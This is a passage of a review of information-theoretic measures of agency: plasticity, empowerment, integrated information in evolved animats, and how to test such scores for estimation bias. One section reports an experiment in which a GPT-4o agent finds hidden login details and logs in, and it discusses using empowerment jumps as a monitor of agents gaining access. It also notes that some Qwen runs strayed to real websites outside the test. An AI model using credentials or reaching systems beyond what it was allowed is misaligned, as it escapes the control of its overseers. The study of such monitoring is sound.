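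The theorem limits the influence an agent actually exerts, not its options. Suppose an agent has a lever with two positions and sees two lights, one set by the lever and the other by a coin toss. If it always moves the lever to match the last coin toss, its plasticity is 1 bit per step. Its actual influence is zero by this definition, because its past observations already reveal every action. But its empowerment, in Klyubin and colleagues' sense, is still 1 bit, because it could have moved the lever differently.

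An agent that has to both learn and control therefore doesn't need to give up options to learn. But it can't make every action both a full response to what it has seen and an independent experiment on the world. It can alternate between the two, because the limit applies to a given stretch of time, or it can use a larger set of actions. It can also learn without immediately acting on what it learns. By this measure, a student who listens to a lecture in silence has no plasticity until the lecture affects what the student does. Abel and colleagues suggest variants of the measure that use an agent's memory or policy instead of its actions.

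They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. Whether a thermostat counts as an agent then depends on whether empowerment means actual or potential influence. A thermostat's actual influence is zero, because when it will switch the heater can be predicted from the temperature readings, but its potential influence is positive.

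Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out what an agent would do if it sought only plasticity. At each step, the agent's reward is

log₂ [π(a | past, new state) / q(a | past)]

where π is its policy and q is the probability of the action before the new state is known. They prove that the agent never needs to act at random. For a deterministic policy, π is 1 and the reward is −log₂ q, so the agent does best when nobody could have predicted its action without seeing the new state. In a world with two states and two actions, it reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and zero empowerment. In a larger grid, bridges led to two rooms. The agent headed for the one where every action had a random result, not the one where it could move freely. Unlike predictive information, plasticity therefore rewards reacting to noise as much as learning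 something useful.

### Proposals worked out on toy problems

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using empowerment to sort AI systems by their degree of agency. Their example is an agent in a T-shaped maze, with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave.

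Before the agent sees the cue, going left and going right have the same expected result, an even chance of cheese or shock, so it has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it sees the cue, all three actions have different, certain results, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. In either arm, its empowerment is zero.

Wilson and colleagues call these intermediate, low and high agency, and argue that highly empowered systems need to be governed through their preferences instead of by external constraints. However, an agent can go from intermediate to high agency in one step and to low agency in the next, so the labels describe its situation more than the agent itself.

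The values also depend on how the researcher encodes the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, each observation includes the agent's position, so left and right look different from the start and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only observations the agent has preferences about, but this requires knowing those preferences.

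Control over something irrelevant also counts as empowerment, as in the earlier example of the hidden secret and the unrelated bits. *Prediction and Empowerment* tests this with a 4-bit secret to identify and 8 unrelated bits to set. An agent that maximises empowerment sets the unrelated bits and gets the secret right 6.2% of the time, the rate for guessing among 16 possibilities. The paper proposes Bridge-Gap Pursuit, which rewards an agent for closing the gaps between what it needs to know or control and what its sensors and tools allow, and this method succeeds every time. These results are exact calculations for small artificial problems, with no trained agents. The method also requires someone to specify which hidden facts matter, so unlike empowerment, it depends on a goal.

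### Measurements on trained agents

*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) measures how far the environment influences agents while they learn from rewards by trial and error. The researchers paused learning at different points and calculated Aut, Aut* and the unique, redundant and synergistic parts of each. In one task, an agent collected food from the corners of a 5-by-5 grid. In the other, it had to memorise a sequence of actions and repeat it.

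The researchers also disturbed the agents' observations, which should affect an agent less if it relies on memory. Some of the parts correlated strongly with reward and with how the agents behaved under these disturbances. Reward alone can't provide this information, because an agent that reacts to each observation can earn as much as one that relies on memory. But the calculations condition only on the environment's present state, so an agent's memories of earlier states can count as its own contribution.

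Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, use a single score, bi-predictability, for how closely observations, actions and outcomes are linked:

P = I(S_t, A_t; S_{t+1}) / [H(S_t) + H(A_t) + H(S_{t+1})]

P provably can't exceed 1/2 in any classical system. A simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, averaged between 0.47 and 0.48. Trained agents controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 0.33.

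Hafez and colleagues interpret the lower score as a drawback of agency. They argue for this but don't prove it, and much of the drop could come from how P is calculated. If actions and readings are equally varied, P can't exceed 1/3, because the entropy of the actions adds to the denominator. A short recording in which no reading or action repeats also gives an estimate of exactly 1/3, even if it is all noise.

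They also require an agent to show a difference between forward and backward uncertainty:

ΔH = H(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t) − H(S_t, A_t | S_{t+1})

For HalfCheetah this was −0.56 bits. But if the readings have the same entropy from one step to the next, ΔH equals −H(A_t | S_t), so it measures only how random the policy is. By this test, a language model would stop being an agent if its user set it to always choose the most likely next word.

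The evidence is stronger for using the scores as an alarm. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the running robot in eight ways, such as changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. Over 168 trials, an alarm based on P, ΔH and the two uncertainties detected 89.3% of the disturbances, while one based on reward detected 44.0%. Its median delay was 42 time windows, compared with 184 for the reward alarm. The comparison somewhat favours the first alarm, because it uses four signals and the other uses one, but P alone took only 74 windows.

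In conversations between the small language model Llama 3.1 8B and three other models, P correlated with a standard measure of textual similarity in 29 of 34 conditions, but with another model's ratings of quality in only 15. P therefore tracks the form of a conversation better than the quality of the answers.

### The empowerment of language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated how much the actions of language-model agents reveal about their later states. They call this effective empowerment:

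average of I(A_t; later state | present state)

The later state is a random number of steps ahead. The measure uses the actions the agent actually chooses, so it isn't a capacity. Those actions vary partly because the researchers gave the agents many different goals. If every run had the same goal and the agent always made the same best move from each state, its score would be zero, however capable it was.

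The states are passages of text, which rarely repeat exactly, so the researchers couldn't rely on counts. They trained a neural network to pick out the true later state from among states in other runs, both with and without the action as input. The difference between its two scores estimates the information in the action. In small games where direct calculation was possible, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

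Without instructions to reason step by step, agents' scores fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The researchers then tested agents on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The table shows effective empowerment and the share of tasks completed for three of the four models.

| Website | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 bits, 11% | 0.51 bits, 14% | 0.38 bits, 12% |
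| Reddit | 0.42 bits, 5% | 0.71 bits, 14% | 0.39 bits, 17% |
| Shopping | 0.50 bits, 16% | 0.69 bits, 13% | 0.55 bits, 15% |
| Shopping administration | 0.36 bits, 9% | 0.46 bits, 15% | 0.36 bits, 17% |

Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and reward on every site except Shopping, where there was no clear relationship. But their reward gives less credit for a task that takes more steps to complete. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment on all four sites but completed the most tasks on only one of them, GitLab. The evidence that empowerment indicates general ability therefore depends partly on how much speed matters.

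High scores also had causes unrelated to ability. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored well on the Reddit tasks partly because 40% of its runs went to real websites outside the test. In a customer-service test for a shop, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. In a similar test for an airline, where the models completed more tasks, scores rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits.

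Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could detect when an agent gains access to more of a system. They hid a username and password on a website, and GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the estimates contain errors of around a tenth of a bit, but the difference between the two scores is larger than that. A monitor could use such jumps to flag important actions without having a list of them in advance. But the agent in this test had to log in to do its job, so the monitor would still need another way to tell authorised access from a break-in.

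## Testing the measures on evolved artificial agents

Evolved animats are simulated creatures with a handful of sensors, internal units and motors. Researchers can check an animat's scores against a complete description of how it works, which nobody could do for the language-model agents. The researchers set the task, so they know exactly how well each animat performs. They also know every connection in its brain, so they can work out what it would do from any state, including states it never enters. Because evolution often produces several brains that solve the same task, they can see whether a measure varies with the task or with the brain.

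### Markov Brains

Most of these studies use Markov Brains, which are networks of small logic gates. In *Markov Brains*, Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017) describe such a brain as a row of numbers, usually bits. Some are for sensors, some are for motors, and the rest are internal. At each step, the environment sets the sensor bits. Then all the gates act at once, each reading a few bits and writing to a few others, and the motor bits determine how the animat moves.

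A table gives each gate's output for every combination of inputs. The table for a two-input gate has four rows and can encode AND, XOR or any other rule. Each new state depends only on the previous one, but the brain can still store information over time. As *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) explains, a unit can keep its bit by writing it back to itself at every step.

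The genome is a list of numbers that encodes the gates. For example, the number 42 followed by 213 marks the start of a gene for a gate whose outputs can be random. The next numbers in the gene specify which bits the gate reads, which bits it writes to, and its table. A mutation can rewire a gate, change its table, or add or remove a gate.

A typical run starts with 100 animats that have random or empty brains. The program tests them all, copies the successful ones more often, mutates the copies and repeats this for tens of thousands of generations. Animats within a run are related, so each run counts as one independent result, and researchers usually do at least 50 runs. They then pick an animat from the end of each run, trace its ancestors back to the start and calculate the measures along that lineage.

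### Integrated information in a maze

Integrated information (Φ) is the information that a network's present state as a whole provides about its past and future states, beyond what the network's parts would provide if it were cut at its weakest point. In the causal version that most later studies use, Φ is zero unless some units influence each other in a loop.

The measure comes from a theory of consciousness, but Farnsworth (2018) argues in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* that biologists can use it to study autonomy without accepting the theory's claims about consciousness.

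Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, tested an earlier version of Φ, calculated from recorded activity. Their animats had six sensors, four internal units and two motors, and had to pass through a series of walls, each with one door. While an animat stood in a doorway, a sensor indicated whether the next door was to the right. This signal disappeared when the animat moved on, so the animat could use the signal only by remembering it.

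The researchers evolved 64 populations of 300 animats for 50,000 generations. The best animat reached 88% of the maximum score. A controller written by hand reached only 93%, because the gates always had to be slightly random. The table shows how closely several measures followed the final scores across the 64 runs.

| Measure | Rank correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Φ of the most integrated part of the brain | 0.937 |
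| Φ with every unit treated as a separate part | 0.784 |
| Sensor–motor information, I(S_t; A_{t+1}) | 0.630 |
| Information from the whole brain's state about its next state | 0.335 |

The last measure has the same formula as unconditional autonomy but counts the sensors as part of the system. It measures how well an animat's current state predicts its next one. It had the weakest relationship with success in the maze and was a poor guide to it.

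The runs fell into two groups. Edlund and colleagues found that no animat could score above 70% without using the door signal, and that most animats that did not pass 70% stayed below about 60%. A split into two groups can by itself produce a rank correlation of up to 0.75, even if the measure does not track differences within each group. The correlation of 0.937 is well above this, but the other correlations could mostly reflect whether an animat had evolved one bit of memory.

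Sensor–motor information, which several of these papers call predictive information, can fail as a measure when an animat relies on memory. If an animat navigated entirely from memory, its sensors and its next movements would be correlated only by accident. Edlund and colleagues found that the measure sometimes failed in animats that had evolved memory, but worked better than they expected in others.

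### Harder tasks and fewer sensors

If integration helps an animat use memory, it should matter more in tasks that need more memory. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) tested this in a game in which blocks fall diagonally and the animat moves left or right to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. The animat has two sensors with a gap between them, up to four internal units and two motors. The researchers evolved 50 populations for 60,000 generations in each of four versions of the game.

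| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Need for memory | Average success | Correlation of Φ with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Low | 94.2% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | Medium | 94.0% | 0.21 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | Medium | 82.9% | 0.27 |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | High | 79.5% | 0.50 |

The correlations are much lower than in the maze, but they measure something different. Albantakis and colleagues followed Φ and success through the generations of each lineage and averaged the results, whereas Edlund and colleagues compared the final animats of different runs. The two studies also used different versions of Φ.

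In the easiest game, 13 lineages reached a perfect score, and seven of them had a Φ of zero. One lineage even improved when its brain lost its feedback loop. In the second game, only six of the 22 perfect animats had a Φ of zero. No animat reached a perfect score in the hardest game, but all eight that scored above 90% had a positive Φ.

The need for memory depends on the animat's body as well as the game. When the researchers disabled one sensor in the easiest game, an animat could no longer recognise a large block from a single pair of readings. Average success fell to 82.8%, and Φ rose. Disabling one motor also raised Φ. Relevant information also depends on how well the body suits the task.

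Φ may also depend on an animat's social environment. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020) reports that animats evolved in groups had the highest Φ at medium group sizes. Φ was significantly lower when an animat's success did not depend on interacting with others.

These tasks do not require integration. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a brain with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any of them given enough units and time. When brains have only four internal units, evolution favours those that use the same units for several purposes, and feedback makes this easier. Much of the link between Φ and success therefore comes from the limit on brain size.

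### What an animat knows beyond its sensor readings

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, measured how much an animat's brain carries about the world that its sensors don't currently show:

R = I(E; M | S)

Here M includes the internal units and the motors. A camera has an R of zero because it holds no information beyond its current sensor reading.

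Marstaller and colleagues evolved 200 populations of Markov Brains and 200 of conventional neural networks for 10,000 generations on another block-catching game. Eighteen of the Markov Brain runs reached a perfect score. None of the neural networks did, though the best made 77 of 80 decisions correctly. The rank correlation between R and success was 0.55 in the Markov Brains. In the neural networks it was −0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. The researchers suspect that memories were harder to form in the neural networks because all the units had to use the same kind of function.

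In the Markov Brains, sensor–motor information rose at first and then fell as internal units took over more control. Albantakis and colleagues saw the same pattern in their two easier games. In the maze, however, animats with more sensor–motor information tended to do better. A low value can therefore come from an animat that ignores its surroundings or from one that remembers them well.

One problem with R is that the researchers have to choose which features of the world to include. Here they chose whether a sensor detected the block, which side the block was on, its size and its direction. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, adds that R measures a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the animat uses the information.

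R also includes synergy. Suppose a lamp is to the left or right of an animat, which looks in a random direction, remembers that direction and senses light or dark. Its memory alone carries no information about the lamp's position, but the memory and the sensor reading together reveal it, so R is 1 bit. The animat has enough information to locate the lamp, but its memory contains only a record of its own behaviour.

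### Tracing an action back to its causes

Researchers can find out whether an animat uses its internal states by looking for the causes of each movement. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) did this in *When is an action caused from within?*, using a method that identifies which earlier states of the sensors and internal units become more probable given a motor's present state.

Suppose a motor turns on only if one sensor and one internal unit are both on. If all earlier states are equally likely, the probability that both were on is 1/4. Learning that the motor is on raises this probability to 1, so the strength of the cause is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Juel and colleagues divide the strength equally among the units involved, so half of the cause is internal. They then trace the causes of those earlier states in the same way, going back up to 15 steps or until only sensors remain.

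They evolved 50 populations in each of three versions of the block game. The baseline was the easiest game above, with two sensors. One variation removed a sensor, and the other used the third game, with two sensors and four block sizes. At least 48 of the 50 populations reached 80% success in each of the two-sensor versions, but only 11 did so with one sensor. The analysis of the one-sensor animats focuses on those 11 populations.

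Animats with one sensor had a larger internal share of causes than the baseline, both one step back and over the whole chain. Animats in the four-size game had about the same internal share as the baseline, but each movement depended on more units at once. In both variations, the chains of causes were longer and more complex, as we would expect if the animats relied more on memory.

The larger share of internal causes in agents with one sensor may be partly due to the number of sensors itself. In a brain with four internal units and two sensors, 67% of the possible causes are internal. Removing a sensor raises this to 80%, even if the brain works the same way.

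The method shows things that the wiring alone does not. The three versions had nearly the same density of connections to the motors, but their sensor and internal causes differed in strength. The same movement by the same animat could also have different causes at different times.

It is harder to decide how far back to trace a movement's causes. An internal unit that triggers a movement may only be storing what a sensor detected three steps earlier, so the cause is internal if we trace back one step but external if we trace back three. Juel and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about whether the cause of a cause is itself a cause.

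### Ninety-seven agents that follow a path

The studies so far each tested a few measures. In the 2021 comparison of autonomy measures, Albantakis calculated a wide range of them for the same set of agents. The agents had to follow a winding path on which a symbol at each turn indicated left or right. There were three conditions, with 50 evolutionary runs in each:

- **Fixed symbols.** One symbol always meant left and the other always meant right.
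- **Two changing symbols.** The meanings were random in each trial, so an agent had to find out which symbol meant which and remember it. This is associative memory.
- **Four changing symbols.** The meanings were again random, but there were four symbols.

The runs lasted 50,000 generations with fixed symbols and 150,000 with changing ones. One agent from the end of each run entered the comparison if it could complete every path. This left 97 agents: all 50 with fixed symbols, 31 with two changing symbols and 16 with four. These 97 agents also completed two paths they had not encountered during evolution.

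Albantakis calculated conditional autonomy (Aut) from the last four sensor readings. The agents' gates were deterministic, so the second term in the formula was zero, and Aut was the uncertainty about an agent's next state given those four readings. It was close to 0 bits with fixed symbols and about 1 bit with changing symbols, and it varied very little among agents in the same condition.

With two changing symbols, the extra bit is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means right. With four symbols, none of the 16 successful agents used both of the sensors that distinguished the symbols, so they may not have needed more memory than with two. Two agents used neither sensor and completed the paths in some other way.

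An agent learns the meaning of a symbol from its environment, so this bit might disappear from Aut if the analyst included a longer history. Albantakis argues against discounting memory altogether, since memory lets an agent respond to more than what is happening now.

The other measures gave a different picture:

| Measure | Differences between conditions | Differences among agents in the same condition |
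|---|---|---|
| Aut, from recorded activity | About 0 bits with fixed symbols, about 1 bit with changing ones | Very small |
| Aut, causal version | Higher with changing symbols | Substantial |
| Internal share of an action's causes | Small compared with the differences within each condition | Substantial |
| Integrated information | Highest on average with two changing symbols | Large, and zero in every agent without feedback between units |

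Unconditional autonomy differed between all three conditions, and agents with feedback between units had the highest values. It correlated at 0.99 with the entropy of the agents' states, so it mostly measured how varied those states were. Transfer entropy and NTIC, the two measures of informational closure, differed little between conditions and had no clear relationship with Φ.

The internal share, calculated one step back, did not correlate with any of the other autonomy measures. To see how this can happen, suppose an internal unit copies a sensor, and a motor copies that unit one step later. The direct cause of every movement is internal, so the internal share is 100%. But the sensor readings determine everything the agent does, so Aut is zero. Conversely, an agent could have a rich memory that rarely affects its movements, which would give it a high Aut and a low internal share.

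### Scores that describe the task and scores that describe the mechanism

In this experiment, conditional autonomy calculated from recorded activity depended mostly on the task. Agents with very different brains got nearly the same score if they had evolved in the same condition, presumably because each had to carry the same bit of information. Comparing an agent from the fixed-symbol condition with one from a changing-symbol condition would therefore mostly measure the difference in how much memory the two tasks need. The causal version of conditional autonomy, the internal share and Φ varied with how each agent worked.

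The definition of Aut doesn't guarantee this. Suppose we give an agent an extra internal unit that switches between 0 and 1 at every step and affects nothing else. The agent's behaviour stays the same, but if the extra unit's state can't be inferred from the sensor readings, Aut rises by 1 bit. The evolved agents had at most four internal units, which may have left little room for activity that the task didn't need. Agents with larger brains might vary much more.

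Differences in the causal scores also need to be interpreted cautiously, because they can come from input states that never occur. Suppose a gate reads two units that are never on at the same time. An OR gate and an XOR gate differ only when both inputs are on, so the agent behaves identically with either. But if an analyst sets the inputs to all four combinations equally often, the XOR gate's output has an entropy of 1 bit and the OR gate's has 0.811 bits. Selection can't favor either gate, so chance determines which one an agent has. Some of the variation in causal autonomy may come from differences like this, which don't affect behavior.

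Recording agents and intervening on them can give opposite results. Albantakis measured how varied the agents' activity was in recordings of them on the path, and also when she put them into every possible state and held their sensors fixed. The two methods ranked the three conditions in opposite orders.

The 97 agents were equally successful but did not all behave the same way, and Albantakis attributes the variation in the internal share partly to their different behavioural strategies. Completely separating mechanism from behaviour would require pairs of agents that respond identically to every sequence of readings but have different wiring.

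### Whether mechanism should matter when behaviour is the same

*A Tale of Two Animats* comes close to such a comparison. It describes two brains that achieved a perfect score in the easiest block game. In one, signals pass only forwards from sensors to motors, apart from units that preserve their own state. In the other, two internal units influence each other. The two brains function very similarly, but Φ is zero in the first and positive in the second.

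Albantakis argues in this essay that only the second animat contains an autonomous entity. The first is "a cascade of switches", and any boundary around a group of switches would be the observer's choice. Describing both animats as trying to catch small blocks predicts their behaviour perfectly, but that goal comes from the researchers' selection rule. On this view, a goal can matter to a system only if the system exists as a unit. The 2021 comparison concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy.

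There is a good argument against making autonomy depend on Φ. If a brain without feedback could solve any task given enough units and time, no performance test could show that an agent has the autonomy Φ is supposed to measure. The correlations between Φ and success show that integration is useful in small brains, but not that it makes a system autonomous. Replacing a brain that has feedback with an equivalent one that doesn't would make no difference to someone who wants to know what an agent will do or how much it can achieve.

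This argument is strongest if the two systems would always behave the same way. Usually researchers know only that they do so in the cases tested, and then the mechanism matters to everyone because it determines how the systems behave in other cases. For example, the OR and XOR gates give the same output except when both inputs are on.

In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) studied a model of nine proteins that control cell division in yeast. A version with fewer connections goes through the same sequence of states in normal operation, but it isn't integrated in every phase. The additional connections make the full network more robust, so that more starting states lead to the correct final state. An observer could therefore tell the two versions apart by disturbing them, but not by watching normal cell division.

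Farnsworth points out that the control system of a single-celled organism could in principle run on electronic circuits and embody the same information. Φ is consistent with this because it depends on how a system's parts influence each other, not on what they are made of. A silicon copy with the same causal structure would have the same Φ, but a copy that produced the same behaviour through a different structure might not.

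*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) compares attempts to find goals in a system's behaviour with attempts to find them in its internal states. Both approaches require interpretation. Behavioural methods depend on how the researcher has defined goals and agents, and internal methods depend on what the researcher takes the internal states to mean. Φ assigns no meaning to the states, so it avoids the second problem but can't identify which goal, if any, an animat has.

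## Checking a score before reading it as agency

An evolved animat's brain is small enough for researchers to calculate its scores exactly. For a bacterium, a robot or a language model, they have to estimate the scores from limited records, and even an exact score can be high for reasons unrelated to agency. Before reading a score as a sign of agency, an analyst should check whether chance could have produced it and whether it reflects a causal influence. If it passes, the next checks are whether it stays high when the system's boundary or the timescale changes, and whether the information benefits the system.

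### Bits that come from too little data

Estimated mutual information is almost never zero, even between unrelated variables. If two people each toss a coin 20 times, the four combinations of heads and tails will rarely come out in exactly the expected proportions, and the formula counts any mismatch as information. For independent variables with r and s possible values and N records, the average estimate is about

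(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives this from the tendency of small samples to make a variable look less varied than it is. The estimated entropy of a variable with r values is too low by about (r − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Mutual information is H(X) + H(E) − H(X, E). The pair has many more possible values than either variable alone, so the subtracted term, H(X, E), is underestimated the most.

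Suppose X and E each have eight states and the analyst has 500 records. The estimated single entropies are each about 0.01 bits too low and the estimated joint entropy is 0.09 bits too low, so the mutual information estimate is 0.07 bits too high. Errors of this size matter when the true value is small. In Bâ's model of a motor-insurance portfolio, a driver's age group carries 0.014 bits about the severity of claims. An estimate of this value from 100 records has a bias of 0.043 bits, three times the true value.

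Conditioning on history increases the bias because each history needs its own table of counts. To estimate conditional autonomy (Aut) with one past state of the environment, the analyst divides the 500 records among eight tables, and the formula gives a bias of 8 × 0.07, or 0.57 bits. With two past states, there are 64 tables of about eight records each. The formula then gives 4.5 bits, more than the 3 bits the system can hold, so the approximation is no longer valid. If all states are equally likely, however, an unrelated system would still score about 1.5 bits on average. With much longer histories, the estimate falls towards zero, as described earlier. An analyst could therefore get almost any value of Aut from the same records by changing the length of the history.

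Transfer entropy has the same problem. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (Barnett and Bossomaier, 2012) shows that the bias grows exponentially with the number of past steps used. For a one-bit system, a one-bit environment and 500 records, the bias is 0.003 bits with one past step of each and 0.08 bits with three of each.

If the records are independent of each other, the spread of chance values is also known, because the estimates multiplied by 2N ln 2 follow a standard chi-square distribution. In the example with eight states each, one unrelated pair in 20 would score above 0.096 bits, so a result of 0.08 bits is no evidence of a connection.

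### Slow changes and shuffled controls

Successive records of an agent are rarely independent. If two unrelated quantities both drift slowly, they can happen to rise together for a long time, and hundreds of records of this one coincidence look like strong evidence that they are related. In *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) correct for this by calculating how many independent records would provide as much evidence as the series. For two unrelated sensors that each keep nine-tenths of their last value, as in the earlier example of predictive information, 500 readings provide only as much evidence as about 52 independent ones.

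Ignoring autocorrelation in a time series can make a significance test useless. When Cliff and colleagues applied standard tests to brain recordings, with a threshold that should have given 5% false positives, they got over 80% for mutual information and over 65% for Granger causality. Systems that keep their state score highly on autonomy, and their records are also the most autocorrelated.

A shuffled control avoids most of the theory. The analyst scrambles the order of one series, recalculates the score, and repeats this hundreds of times to see what scores arise without any connection. However, shuffling single records also destroys the slow drift, so the control scores come out too low. *Cross Mutual Information* describes a better procedure:

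1. Cut one series into blocks that are longer than the time over which it resembles itself.
2. Shuffle the blocks and leave the other series alone.
3. Recalculate the score, and repeat until there are enough shuffled scores for comparison.

An alternative is to slide one series along the other, moving the values that run past the end back to the beginning. This preserves the drift almost perfectly, but *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) warns that a short, slowly changing recording has too few shifts far enough apart to count as separate controls.

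Making many comparisons can also produce high scores by chance. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (Kirkley, 2025) looked for transfer entropy between 18 air-quality stations in Hong Kong, which allow 306 directed links. A shuffle test at the 5% level found 93 links, although about 15 would be expected by chance alone. Correcting for the number of tests left 32. Kirkley's measure, which subtracts the information needed to describe the table of counts and can be negative, left 20. A search for the boundary with the highest score makes far more comparisons, so the analyst should run the whole search on the shuffled data as well.

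### Corrections and a limit on guarantees

The simplest correction is to subtract the expected bias. It works well when there is plenty of data and correction is least needed. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares several corrections on data from artificial neural networks. With well-sampled data, the simple correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between repeated runs. With sparse data, it averaged 3.7 bits and produced estimates as low as −3.2 bits, an impossible value. More sophisticated corrections also failed on the sparse data, but they gave no impossible values to alert the analyst.

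Another method is to check how the estimate changes with the amount of data. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) recalculates the information from fractions of the data and extends the trend to an unlimited amount. In the example with eight states each, two unrelated variables would score about 0.14 bits with 250 records and 0.07 bits with 500. The estimate halves when the data double, so extending the trend gives zero.

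Large amounts of information are hard to establish by any method. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that give a minimum value for the mutual information and are right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that, with N independent samples, such a method will almost always give a minimum of no more than

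2 ln N + 5 nats

This is about 25 bits for 500 samples and 47 bits for a million. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take nearly 10^14 samples.

The proof uses the fact that a sample of N with no repeats could come from an enormous range of possibilities or from a range only somewhat larger than N². The sample looks the same either way, but the smaller range limits the information to about 2 ln N nats. The theorem matters for claims that an agent has hundreds of bits of information about its surroundings, as it might if its states were images or pages of text, but it doesn't affect scores of a bit or two. An analyst can still estimate large values by making assumptions about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other, but the result could be above or below the true value.

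### Intervening on the system

A score that passes these tests may still come from a common cause. *Common solar wind drivers behind magnetic storm-magnetospheric substorm dependency* (2018) examines apparently significant information between two kinds of disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field and attributes it to the solar wind, which drives both. Shuffling couldn't have revealed the common cause, because the correlation was real.

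*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) bases its scores on interventions in elementary cellular automata, the simplest kind, which have 256 possible rules. In principle, the experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flip one cell, then measures how much information a later cell carries about the toss. The rules are deterministic, so the result is 1 bit if the flip changes the later cell and zero if it doesn't. The researchers can run the automaton both with and without the flip, so there is no sampling error for any given starting state.

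This shortcut doesn't work in a noisy system. Suppose a later cell is the XOR of the flipped cell and a fresh coin toss. If the experimenter repeats the run with the same toss, flipping the first cell always changes the later one. But an observer who can't see the toss learns nothing about the first cell from the later one, so the information is zero.

The automaton was a ring of 210 cells, with one rule for ten focal cells (the system) and another for the remaining 200 (the environment). LuValle and colleagues let it run for 64 steps, flipped one cell and followed the effects for another 32. They measured three things on a scale from 0 to 1:

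- **Outward influence** is the average share of environment cells within reach that change after a flip in the system.
- **Inward influence** is the same in the other direction.
- **Retention** is the share of the system's cells that still differ in the last 16 steps after a flip inside it, while the environment is held to its original course.

They combined these into two scores:

coupling = retention × (outward + inward)

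direction = (outward − inward) / (outward + inward)

Coupling runs from 0 to 2. Direction runs from −1, when all the influence is inward, to +1, when it is all outward.

The researchers tested 2,000 ordered pairs of rules, each from 16 random starting states. Coupling was positive in 1,625 pairs and zero in 375. Of the positive pairs, 725 had greater outward influence and 900 had greater inward influence. The coupling scores were highly repeatable, with a rank correlation of 0.975 between scores from the two halves of the starting states.

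None of these automata had a task. In a separate control, every cell followed rule 90, which sets each cell to the XOR of its two neighbours. The control's coupling was 0.123, compared with a median of 0.004 in the scan. Causal influence in both directions is therefore easy to find in systems that nobody would call agents.

Direction can be misleading even when it is measured correctly. With rule 250 in the system and rule 30 in the environment, direction had its maximum value, +1, because there was no inward influence. But outward influence was only 0.059, and retention and coupling were both zero.

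### Moving the boundary and changing the timescale

The glider's autonomy depended on where the analyst drew its boundary, and the scores of LuValle and colleagues' automata also changed when the researchers varied the width of the system. With rule 45 in the system and rule 2 in the environment, direction changed as follows:

| Width of the system (cells) | Direction |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.438 |
| 10 | −0.238 |
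| 20 | +0.115 |

The narrowest version alone would suggest that the environment mostly influences the system, while the widest suggests the opposite. But widening the system also put more cells under rule 45, so the comparison changed the rules as well as the boundary. The researchers point this out and say that a direct test would keep every cell's rule fixed and move only the boundary, which they have not yet done.

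An analyst can look for errors in a program by making a change that should not affect the scores. In one such check, adding distant cells that could not affect the result left the scores exactly the same in all 50 tests.

LuValle and colleagues also suggest measuring how much a system's scores vary across a set of reasonable boundaries. Stable scores alone would not be enough to show agency, since an inert object would score zero wherever the analyst drew the boundary. The analyst also has to choose the set of boundaries before seeing the results, or test it on new data, to avoid keeping only the boundaries that give similar scores.

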